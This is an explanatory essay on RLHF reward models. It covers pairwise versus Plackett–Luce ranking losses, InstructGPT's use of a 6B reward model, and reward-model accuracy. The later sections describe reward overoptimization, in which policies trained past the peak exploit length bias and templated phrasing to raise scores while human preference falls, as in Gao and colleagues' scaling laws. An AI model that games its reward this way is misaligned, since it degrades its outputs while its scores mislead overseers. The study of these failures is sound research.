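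With more than one epoch, however, the reward model quickly overfitted and its validation loss clearly got worse. The SFT model's validation loss also began to worsen after its first epoch, but OpenAI trained it for 16 because its answers kept improving according to both labelers and the reward model. The SFT model's loss measures how well it predicts the exact words of a demonstration, which isn't quite its purpose. There was no similar reason to accept a worse validation loss for the reward model, because that loss measures how well it predicts people's preferences, which is what it was built to do.

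*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses a toy problem with three options to offer an explanation of why reward models deteriorate so soon. The true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. That single comparison goes the wrong way with probability 0.27. If it does, the third option has won its only comparison, so the loss is lowest when its score is infinitely far above the first option's, and a policy trained on these scores picks the third option. If the comparison goes the right way, the best-fitting gap is still infinite, but in the first option's favor.

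This is the same weakness that Bradley described for products that always lose. It matters more for language models, because almost every answer is new and most pairs were presumably judged by only one labeler. Long training can push the score gaps in such pairs towards extremes, and stopping after one pass limits this. In a neural network the answers share weights, so one score can't go to infinity independently of the others as it can in the toy problem, but a large network can still memorize individual judgments. Zhu and colleagues propose moving the labels part of the way towards the model's own predictions after each epoch, which reduces the influence of judgments that the rest of the data don't support. They report that this beat standard training both on toy problems and with neural networks.

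### A probability for the whole ranking

Splitting a ranking into pairs isn't the only way to train on it. The Plackett–Luce model assigns a probability to the whole order. It assumes that the labeler picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on down to the last two. Each pick follows the softmax that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 for choosing the best of four, and the probability of the ranking is the product:

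P(ranking) = ∏ₖ exp(rₖ) / [exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)]

Here rₖ is the score of the answer in place k. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

In the example, the predicted probability of picking A first is 0.486. The probability of then picking B from the remaining three is 0.425, and the probability of picking C over D is 0.818. The product of these is 0.169, the predicted probability of the labeler's ranking, so the loss is −log 0.169 ≈ 1.78.

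Plackett–Luce needs the same K scores as the pairs do, so the network runs just as often. It also requires the same grouping by prompt, because the formula uses all K scores at once. Pairs therefore have no advantage over Plackett–Luce in saving computation or protecting against repeated answers.

The two losses also push the scores in much the same way. The table shows the pushes in the example, with those from the six pairs added up instead of averaged:

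| Answer | Six pairs | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.74 | +0.51 |
| B | +0.41 | +0.36 |
| C | −0.67 | −0.53 |
| D | −0.48 | −0.34 |

The pairs give larger totals because they include some of the same information more than once, but the directions are the same and the proportions are similar.

Language-model developers have used both. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a Plackett–Luce loss.

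### What the pairs lose

Statisticians use the term "rank-breaking" for splitting rankings into pairs. The method wrongly treats each pair as independent evidence, although the pairs overlap, as they did with the three book summaries. Six independent comparisons could turn out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are possible rankings of four answers, and the other 40 contain a cycle. In the example, multiplying the six pairwise probabilities gives 0.129 instead of 0.169, because some of the probability goes to the cyclic results, which no ranking can produce.

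Splitting rankings into pairs doesn't by itself make the scores wrong. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) explains that if rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, the order of any two items within them follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same strengths. With enough data, the split pairs therefore lead to the same scores as the full rankings, but it takes more rankings to reach the same precision.

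Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared splitting each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT did, with using the full Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text, which is like training only the scalar head and keeping the rest of the network fixed. Under that assumption, they proved that both methods' estimates converge to the true weights and that Plackett–Luce gives smaller errors once there is a lot of data. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, Plackett–Luce was more accurate, and the difference was larger with nine answers than with four.

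How much precision is at stake? A simple case gives a sense of the scale. Suppose labelers rank the same K answers again and again, and all K are in truth equally good. An answer's number of wins is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to K−1, and the variance of the estimated scores works out as proportional to

4(K+1) / 3K for split pairs

(K−1) / (K−H) for Plackett–Luce, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

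| Answers ranked | Pairs | Independent comparisons that would be equally informative | Extra rankings needed with split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 14% |

Splitting would therefore require at most a seventh more rankings in InstructGPT's case. The overlap between pairs has a much larger effect. The 36 pairs from nine answers contain about as much information as 11 separate comparisons, and probably less in practice, because one labeler's quirks affect all 36. For example, a labeler who dislikes bulleted lists will mark down a list in every pair that contains one.

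By the same calculation, a ranking of nine answers should get about three times the weight of a ranking of four in this simple case. A shuffled dataset gives it six times the weight, while OpenAI's averaging gives both the same weight and so somewhat undervalues longer rankings. That may be reasonable, since people find it harder to rank many items reliably. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for preferences among no more than seven options, and InstructGPT's longest rankings had nine.

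Plackett–Luce has this advantage only if labelers work from the top down, choosing one winner at a time. InstructGPT's labelers instead rated each answer separately, then sorted the answers into ranks from best to worst. Plackett–Luce also handles near-duplicate answers poorly, as the 2019 softmax does. Splitting the ranking into pairs requires only that the choice within each pair roughly follows the Bradley–Terry formula, however the labeler produced the full order. The pairwise loss may well be safer with real labelers, even though it is slightly less efficient under ideal conditions.

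### Ties

Pairs also make ties easier to handle. The standard Plackett–Luce model cannot represent two answers with the same rank, so a program would have to break the tie at random or use an extended formula. With pairs, the program leaves out the tied pair and keeps the rest.

But leaving out ties exaggerates the difference between answers that people often find equally good. Suppose labelers compare two kinds of answer and prefer the first 50% of the time, prefer the second 10% of the time, and call a tie the remaining 40%. Without the ties, the odds are 5 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6 between the scores. Christiano and colleagues had instead counted a tie as half a win for each side, which would make the split 70% to 30% and the gap only 0.85.

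In statistics, splitting rankings into pairs is known as rank-breaking. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) examines the common practice of taking every available pair from partial orderings, in which the order of some items is unknown, and weighting all the pairs equally. The resulting estimates can stay wrong however much data there is. This problem doesn't arise with complete rankings, and *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) shows that simple rank-breaking then has error bounds comparable to those of a method that uses the full ranking. InstructGPT's rankings were complete except for ties. How far the ties distorted its scores depends on how common they were, which Ouyang and colleagues don't report.

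*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) avoids dependent pairs by breaking each ranking into pairs with no item in common, which are independent under the Plackett–Luce model. This is useful in a statistical test, where overstating the evidence leads to false discoveries. It would discard too much information for training a reward model, because nine answers give only four such pairs, while the full set is worth about 11 independent pairs.

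### Whether the choice matters in practice

Experiments with neural networks haven't confirmed the theoretical advantage of Plackett–Luce. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that builds ranked lists of robot behaviours and trains a reward model on them, using the pairwise loss in its main version. When the researchers switched to a Plackett–Luce loss on ten behaviours at a time, training was less stable and the robot succeeded less often on all but two tasks, both of which involved sweeping an object.

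Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, made a closer comparison, also with a simulated robot arm. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked sets of three, four or five pictures of the arm by progress on its task. The researchers then trained one reward model on the rankings with Plackett–Luce and another on all the pairs implied by rankings of the same length, so that both methods used the same number of requests to the ranking model. Neither method was consistently better. On each of the three tasks, Plackett–Luce did about as well as the alternatives or better with at least one ranking length, and its best configuration succeeded 86% of the time. But the best length varied, and a method tested at three lengths per task has a better chance of coming out ahead by luck than a baseline tested once.

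Katkuri and colleagues also summarize work by Lee, Yi and Oh that found a similar gap between theory and practice. Longer rankings can in theory reduce the amount of feedback needed under the Plackett–Luce model, but when Lee's group trained on the same rankings both whole and split into pairs, using pairs was faster and gave better results. In favor of Plackett–Luce, they cite a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that it is less fragile when preferences are nearly certain, which is when small changes to one comparison can greatly alter the predictions for others.

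The robot studies are only indirect evidence about InstructGPT. The rankings in the 2026 study came from a model rather than from people, who can tire, and judging how far a robot arm has moved a drawer is a narrower task than choosing the best of nine answers to a customer's request. Still, splitting rankings into pairs loses little in theory, and the experiments show no consistent loss. On this evidence, OpenAI gave up little by keeping the pairwise loss from 2020. Keeping the pairs from one prompt together made a clear difference to its reward model, but a Plackett–Luce loss would have kept them together too.

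## Why did InstructGPT use a 6B reward model rather than a 175B one?

OpenAI used a 6B reward model for InstructGPT because 175B reward models were harder to train and greatly increased the compute that PPO needed, while in early experiments the 6B models led to policies that were just as good. The 175B models could reach a lower validation loss, which means they might predict labelers' choices better. A single 6B reward model scored the answers of all three InstructGPT policies, which had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization work, the reward model had always been the same size as the policy.

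### The reasons and the evidence for them

Ouyang and colleagues found that reward model training was less stable at 175B. This mattered mainly because the value function again started as a copy of the reward model, and the instability made the 175B models less suitable as a starting point. Ouyang and colleagues don't describe the instability, but the word generally means that the loss jumps or diverges in some runs, often because of the learning rate.

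A reward model needs only one successful training run. The researchers can discard runs that fail and freeze the weights from one that succeeds. The value function has to keep learning throughout PPO, on answers that change as the policy changes. InstructGPT's PPO runs used 256,000 answers in batches of 512, with eight updates per batch, or about 4,000 updates in total, compared with 519 for training the reward model. If the value function goes wrong partway through, PPO compares every answer with a bad prediction and can make good answers less likely.

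The 6B reward models were stable across a wide range of learning rates. Using one of them for every policy also made it easier to see the effect of policy size. In 2020, the 6.7B policy had beaten the 1.3B policy, but it had also trained against a larger reward model, so some of its advantage may have come from better scores. A single 175B reward model would have allowed the same comparison, but even the smallest policy would have had to train against it.

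OpenAI also used the 6B reward model's scores to help choose among SFT models and among versions of the baselines. Two of the researchers competed, spending an hour each, to find an opening text that would get plain GPT-3 to follow instructions. The winning text was the one that led GPT-3 to give the answers with the highest reward model score.

Most of OpenAI's reasons come without published data:

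| Claim | Published support |
|---|---|
| 175B reward models could reach a lower validation loss | No losses or accuracies |
| Their training was less stable | No training curves or number of failed runs |
| They would greatly increase the cost of PPO | No measurements, but it follows from the sizes |
| 6B reward models were stable across learning rates | A statement that changes of up to 50% made little difference |
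| 6B reward models led to equally strong policies | No results from the preliminary experiments |
| Using one reward model makes policies easier to compare | A point of experimental design, which needs no data |

The claim that the policies were equally strong is the one that most needs data. Ouyang and colleagues don't say how many policies they compared, how large the policies were, or whether labelers judged them. Even their main comparisons have margins of error of 2 to 4 points, so preliminary tests could easily have missed a modest advantage for the 175B reward models.

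The published results show that a 6B reward model can improve a policy 29 times its size. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175B SFT model 73% of the time. A larger reward model might have improved the policy further.

### What a 175B reward model would have cost

PPO training uses four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reward model, and the value function. With a 1.3B policy, these total 14.6 billion parameters if the reward model and value function are 6B each (1.3 + 1.3 + 6 + 6), and about 353 billion if they are 175B each (1.3 + 1.3 + 175 + 175).

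Parameters don't all take up the same amount of memory, because PPO trains the value function and leaves the reward model frozen. Ouyang and colleagues stored weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, and kept a more precise 32-bit master copy. They trained with Adam, an optimization algorithm that keeps two running averages for every weight. A frozen network needs only the 16-bit weights. If the gradients take 16 bits and Adam's averages 32 bits each, which is a common arrangement, the bytes per parameter are:

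frozen network: 2

network in training: 2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (master copy) + 8 (Adam's averages) = 16

A value function takes about eight times as much memory as a frozen reward model of the same size. At 6B, the value function takes 96 gigabytes and the reward model takes 12. At 175B, they take 2,800 and 350 gigabytes.

The table applies this arithmetic to all three policies. It leaves out the intermediate results each network stores while it runs, so actual requirements would have been higher.

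| Policy | Parameters, 6B reward model and value function | Parameters, 175B reward model and value function | Memory, 6B | Memory, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 14.6B | 353B | 0.13 TB | 3.2 TB |
| 6B | 24B | 362B | 0.22 TB | 3.3 TB |
| 175B | 362B | 700B | 3.3 TB | 6.3 TB |

Using 175B reward and value networks instead of 6B ones would have multiplied total parameters and memory by 24 when training the 1.3B policy and slightly less than doubled them when training the 175B policy. Computation would have grown in about the same proportions, assuming the usual rule of thumb that training a network on a token takes three times as much computation as running it.

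Even doubling the compute would have been a problem, because compute was already limited for the largest policy. Ouyang and colleagues tried only two PPO learning rates at 175B, while at 1.3B and 6B they searched a tenfold range.

But the reward model and the value function don't have to be the same size. OpenAI could have paired a frozen 175B reward model with a 6B value function initialized from a separate 6B reward model. By the same arithmetic, the 175B policy would have needed about 3.6 TB, only a tenth more than with a 6B reward model. For the 1.3B policy, memory would have risen from 0.13 TB to 0.47 TB, still far less than the 3.2 TB needed if the reward model and value function were both 175B.

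This arrangement would also have avoided using the unstable network as the value function. The value function would have started out predicting a different reward model's scores, but it trains throughout PPO, so it could presumably have adjusted. The published objections therefore apply mostly to a 175B value function. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why they didn't mix the sizes, but if the 6B reward model really did lead to equally strong policies, they had little reason to try.

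### Which weights the reward model started from

Ouyang and colleagues describe the reward model's starting weights in two ways. In the main text, it starts from the SFT model, as in 2020. In an appendix, the final reward model starts from a 6B GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public datasets. Most of these consist of questions, such as BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about a passage, while MultiNLI is for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They chose this start "mostly for historical reasons" and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model.

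The appendix specifically describes the final reward model, so it is probably more accurate about the network behind the published results, while the main text probably describes the general method. The similar results from all three starting points suggest that the 2020 switch from a plain pretrained model to an SFT model made little difference, although there are again no figures. This is plausible because all three shared GPT-3's pretraining, which involved far more text than any of the fine-tuning.

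Starting from a model that has already learned from preferences seems to make more difference. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers, then fine-tuned them on smaller sets of labeled comparisons. When a 7B model was fine-tuned on about 7,000 comparisons, the earlier Stack Exchange training raised its accuracy at predicting people's votes between chatbot answers from 63.3% to 64.9%. Its accuracy at rejecting well-written answers that were wrong or off topic rose from 78.9% to 86.6%. With 800,000 comparisons, the gains shrank to 0.6 and 2.3 points, so the earlier training helps most when labels are scarce.

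### How much accuracy a larger reward model adds

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the model's size raised validation accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1.

Going from 6B to 175B takes 4.9 doublings. At 1.8 points per doubling, this would take the InstructGPT reward model from about 72% to 81%. That prediction is uncertain because it assumes the trend continues for models 13 times larger than the largest reward model in the 2020 study, which had 13 billion parameters, and on a much wider range of tasks than summarization.

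Disagreement among labelers also limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, four labelers preferred one summary of a bride's post about her anxiety over dress shopping and three preferred another, so a reward model could predict at most four of the seven choices correctly.

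It may seem to follow that no reward model can be more than 73% accurate, but that isn't quite true. For any pair, let p be the share of labelers who prefer the more popular answer. Two labelers picked at random agree if both choose that answer or both choose the other one. The best possible model always predicts the more popular answer. So, averaging over all pairs and leaving out ties,

agreement between two labelers = average of p² + (1 − p)²

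best possible accuracy = average of p

How far apart these two numbers are depends on how the disagreement is spread:

| How labelers disagree | Agreement | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits them 84% to 16% | 73% | 84% |
| They are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest | 73% | 73% |

These are the two extremes, so with 73% agreement, the highest possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. A model can predict a labeler's choice better than another typical labeler can, because it learns from many people and can approximate the majority view. But to reach 81%, the model would have to be almost perfect and nearly all the pairs would have to be about equally contested. In practice, some comparisons are obvious and others are toss-ups, which lowers the limit.

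Much of the disagreement seems to be noise that a model can average out. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time when they judged separately, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Stiennon and colleagues also found that low-confidence labels were worth including in the training data, and that excluding the labelers who agreed least with others didn't help. A larger reward model might therefore match people's considered judgments better while its accuracy on single labels rises very little.

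### What OpenAI found with 175B reward models in WebGPT

OpenAI had already used a 175B reward model a few months before InstructGPT. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They built systems with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, each with a reward model the same size as its policy. Each reward model started as a model that imitated human demonstrations and was then trained on about 16,000 comparisons.

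The main WebGPT systems used best-of-n instead of PPO, and the largest chose from 64 answers to each question. Best-of-n has no value function and requires no further training of the policy, so neither of OpenAI's main objections to a 175B reward model applies. But the system has to generate 64 answers every time someone asks a question. That would have been expensive for a model like InstructGPT, which OpenAI's customers used for all kinds of requests.

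Nakano and colleagues also trained a 175B policy with PPO. In 58% of comparisons, labelers preferred its answers to those of a model trained only to imitate demonstrations, compared with 68% for best-of-64. Part of this gap may be specific to web search, since a system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more pages and choose between answers after seeing what it found. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from the imitation model and best-of-n, so PPO may have exploited its flaws more easily.

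On the effect of size, WebGPT's results are very different from those of 2020:

| | Summaries (2020) | Web answers (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model sizes | 160M to 13B | 760M to 175B |
| Accuracy gained per doubling of size | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Accuracy gained per doubling of comparisons | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Gain that the size trend implies from 6B to 175B | 8.8 points | 1.9 points |

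WebGPT's estimate is more relevant to InstructGPT because it includes a 175B reward model, so it doesn't require extrapolation. However, its size trend was noisy, and the two tasks are quite different. The gains may also shrink as models grow. The 2020 study included a 160M model, which probably had more to gain from extra parameters than a 6B one.

If WebGPT's figures held for InstructGPT, doubling the number of comparisons would have improved the reward model's accuracy about as much as making the model 29 times larger. OpenAI would also have paid for the labels only once, but it would have had to use the larger model in every PPO run.

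### Later evidence on size

Wang and colleagues ran a more recent test with the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba. The table shows how many points more accurate the 72B reward model was than the 7B one when both were trained on the same labeled comparisons, without the extra forum data. The scores are adjusted for length and formatting.

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
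|---|---|---|---|
| People's votes between chatbot answers | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Correct answers to questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | +6.7 | +6.8 | +11.1 |
| Correct answers to mathematics problems (MATH) | −1.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Answers with subtle flaws (RewardBench) | +3.6 | +7.0 | +2.7 |
| Harmless answers (RMB) | −3.3 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

Going from 7B to 72B is about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling added 0.4 to 0.6 points on people's votes. That is close to WebGPT's figure and well below the 2020 figure. The gain was much larger on MMLU-Pro, where telling right answers from wrong ones takes knowledge that a small model may lack. On harmlessness, the larger model did no better and mostly did worse.

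Models trained on forum votes alone show a similar pattern. On tests with objectively correct answers, the 1.5B model didn't improve on any with more training, the 7B model improved slightly on two, and the 72B model improved on all of them. But on tests of people's preferences, none of the models improved steadily with more data, and there was no clear difference between 7B and 72B.

Wang and colleagues trace part of this to length and formatting. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. Larger models, and models with more training, relied less on length, which lowers their scores on tests whose judges favour long answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, lists, headers and bold text, the 72B model did better than the 7B one on people's preferences, though still slightly worse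 on labels from GPT-4.

Reward models are meant to improve policies, so a more direct test than accuracy is whether a larger reward model leads to better answers. Wang and colleagues had a 7B chatbot write 256 answers to each question and used each reward model to select one. On Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, the 72B model's selections scored significantly better. On AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, the difference was clear only after correcting for answer length.

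This gives some reason to doubt that the InstructGPT policies would have been equally strong with a 175B reward model. But the test used best-of-n instead of PPO, and an AI judge instead of people. InstructGPT's customers also asked for new text far more often than they asked open questions. If the later results carry over, choosing 6B probably reduced accuracy only a little on writing tasks and more on questions that needed factual knowledge.

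## How well did the scores track human judgment, and when did they stop?

OpenAI's reward models of 2020 and 2022 predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would, on texts like those in their training data. The scores stopped tracking human judgment when a policy was optimized too strongly for high scores and began to write text unlike anything the labelers had compared. Researchers couldn't locate that point from validation accuracy alone, so they had to keep training policies after their outputs stopped improving.

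### Agreement on unseen summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their 6.7B reward model gave the higher score to the summary a labeler preferred. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model with the same settings, so the reward model couldn't do well just by recognizing the output of a better model. The table also shows how often two labelers agreed, and how often a labeler preferred the longer summary or the one with the higher ROUGE score.

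| Source of both summaries | Another labeler | Reward model | Longer summary | Higher ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Reddit posts, 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Reddit posts, 6.7B policy trained on the reward model | 60.4% | 62.3% | 55.8% | 49.9% |
| News articles, 6.7B supervised model | 66.9% | 66.5% | 62.4% | 55.2% |

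Guessing would give 50%. In every row the reward model comes within about two points of the labelers' agreement with one another. Its accuracy falls to 62.3% on summaries from the trained policy, but the labelers also agree less often on these, probably because the summaries are closer in quality and harder to rank. ROUGE does no better than guessing on them.

The news row tests whether the reward model learned something about summaries in general, since it had trained only on Reddit posts. A result of 66.5% against 66.9% looks like nearly perfect transfer. However, a rule that always picks the longer summary gets 62.4% on the same pairs, and the reward model itself picked the longer summary 64.7% of the time. Its real advantage over simply measuring length was therefore about 4 points. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% as the accuracy of the smaller, 1.3B reward model on news. The detailed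 results give 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length, so the main text seems to have picked up the wrong figure.)

### Edits, swapped roles and length

Agreement rates don't show which differences between two summaries of the same post affect the reward model's score, so Stiennon and colleagues built pairs that differ in only one respect.

In one test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. The 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and people preferred it 84.1% of the time. Because the two versions share most of their words, the reward model has to respond to the detail that changed. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that "she left me" might become "I left her". This makes the summary false but hardly changes its vocabulary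 or length. The 6.7B model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, and the 1.3B model 92.9%.

The weak spot appeared when the researchers looked separately at edits that improved a summary by making it shorter. People preferred these edits 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored them higher only 62.6% of the time. The paper's appendix splits the edits by direction, with slightly different figures:

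| Effect of the improving edit | People preferred it | Reward model scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Longer summary | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 66.0% |

The reward model had learned to give length more weight than the labelers did. When an edit improves a text by adding to it, the better version is also longer, so a model that relied partly on length would still choose correctly. When an edit improves a text by cutting it, relying on length favors the worse version. People also preferred the shortening edits less often, so those edits may have been smaller improvements, or people may mildly prefer length themselves. Neither possibility explains why the model matched people on edits that added text but fell about 10 points short on edits that cut it.

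Some artificial summaries exposed other shortcuts. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the question higher about two times in three. The training data probably explains this, because around two thirds of the posts came from forums about relationships, where people usually want advice. The 6.7B model made this mistake only a quarter of the time, but it did worse than the 1.3B model on a different test. When one summary was the post's title and the other was the title repeated, the 6.7B model scored the single title higher only 58% of the time, against 85% for the 1.3B model.

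### People who didn't label the training data

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT's reward model had learned the habits of the particular people who labeled its data. They split the labelers into five groups and held out each group in turn, training a reward model on the other four groups' choices and testing it on the held-out group. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds. Accuracy was 72.4% (±0.4) on labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% (±0.9) on held-out labelers.

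The 2.8-point difference is about an eighth of the reward model's advantage over guessing, so most of what the model had learned also applied to labelers it had no data from. But those labelers had passed the same screening test as the labelers who supplied its training data, followed the same instructions and asked about difficult cases in the same chat room. OpenAI may therefore have taught both groups some of the preferences they shared.

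Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second set of labelers through the same companies, without the screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original group. This makes it less likely that screening had selected people with unusual preferences. However, the comparison tested the finished policies rather than the reward model's scores, and the new labelers came from the same labor market.

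The score represents the averaged judgments of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions in judging answers to prompts written largely by OpenAI's customers. Those customers weren't representative of the public either, because for most of the project they came from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees. The contractors could see each prompt but not what the customer wanted the answer for.

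Regrouping the same labelers doesn't test how well the score would fit people who speak other languages, hold different values, or are the subject of an answer. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, it might be right to give more weight to labelers from that group. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices averages over them instead. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so it is hard to tell from the data where people disagreed.

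The labeling instructions also affected the model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B InstructGPT model generated a reply that nobody could accurately predict the result, with a list of unknown factors, though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They suspect that the reward model learned this preference and that the policy, trained on its scores, then hedged even on questions with a plain answer. As with the copied summaries of 2019, the reward model may have predicted its labelers' judgments accurately and still made the policy's answers worse.

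### What happened past the peak in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy could safely raise the score. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that each policy ended up a different distance from the supervised model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

A moderate amount of training improved the summaries. With more training, labelers liked the summaries less and less, while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the scores and the labelers' preferences were anti-correlated, so training for higher scores made the summaries worse.

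The researchers published samples from a policy about 250 nats from the supervised model, roughly 14 times as far as the 1.3B policy in their main results. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The other samples follow much the same template, whether the post is about a landlord, a roommate or a lost job. In them, somebody stubbornly does something despite a reasonable compromise, which is "negatively effecting" several areas of life, and they often end in a misspelled plea for help.

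These summaries are long and still convey the rough gist of the post. Both features probably raised their scores, since the reward models favored longer summaries and the smaller one also favored summaries that ended by asking for advice. No labeler had seen a summary like this when the reward model was trained, so the data hadn't taught it to score them low. As with the endless Pong volleys in 2017, the policy was training against a reward model that was not being corrected with new labels.

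Hand-written metrics have the same problem, and Stiennon and colleagues found that it is worse for ROUGE than for their reward models. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the 1.3B supervised model and chose the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models. This method, called best-of-n, uses only the order of the scores, so the difference in units between ROUGE and a reward model doesn't matter.

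In best-of-n sampling, the summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving at a smaller n than those selected by the reward models, and at a much lower level of human preference. The reward models, trained on comparisons, could therefore be optimized further than the standard metric, though still only to a limited extent. The researchers also found that best-of-n and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although the PPO policies had moved further from the supervised model to reach it.

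### Measuring the curve with an artificial judge

Each point on the 2020 curve required many human judgments, so mapping how the peak depends on the reward model's size or data was too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6B reward model and treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies to raise a proxy's score, in most runs without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

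The gold score rose and then fell, as human preference had in 2020. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the curves well when they measured distance from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL:

gold score with best-of-n = d (α − β d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d (α − β log d)

The scores start at 0 for the initial policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly it later bends down. (The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the start.)

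Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the location and height of the peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | α / β | exp(α/β) |

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, where the average answer is 1.25 standard deviations better than at the start. The gain disappears at d = 5, or 25 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. With these values, best-of-n would become impractical long before it made answers worse than the starting policy's. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each update starts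 from the policy that the last one produced. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

One of these formulas, the one for best-of-n, also fit data collected after it was chosen. The researchers chose it using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, about 6 nats, and it still fit when they ran an experiment with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. This is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data, which almost any formula can be made to match.

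### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues separate two causes, using a classification of ways in which a measure fails once it becomes a target. The first is plain noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random error, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a proxy score of s, the average gold score is then

s × (variance of gold scores) / (variance of gold scores + variance of errors)

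If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the gold scores, an answer's expected gold score is 0.8 times its proxy score, so an answer that scores 2 on the proxy is worth 1.6 on average. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that inflate the score, so the true gain is smaller than the proxy gain. But under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why the curve turns down.

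The researchers blame this mismatch mainly on texts outside the range of the training data. If longer answers in the training data are always better, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep adding text after it stops helping. They based this example on other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, in which policies gave very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The length bias found in 2020 evidently wasn't limited to summaries.

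### Size, data and penalties

Larger proxies led to better gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, α could stay the same for every proxy size, while β shrank steadily as the proxy grew. A smaller β makes the gold score peak higher and later, so a policy can be optimized further against a larger reward model before the gold score starts to fall.

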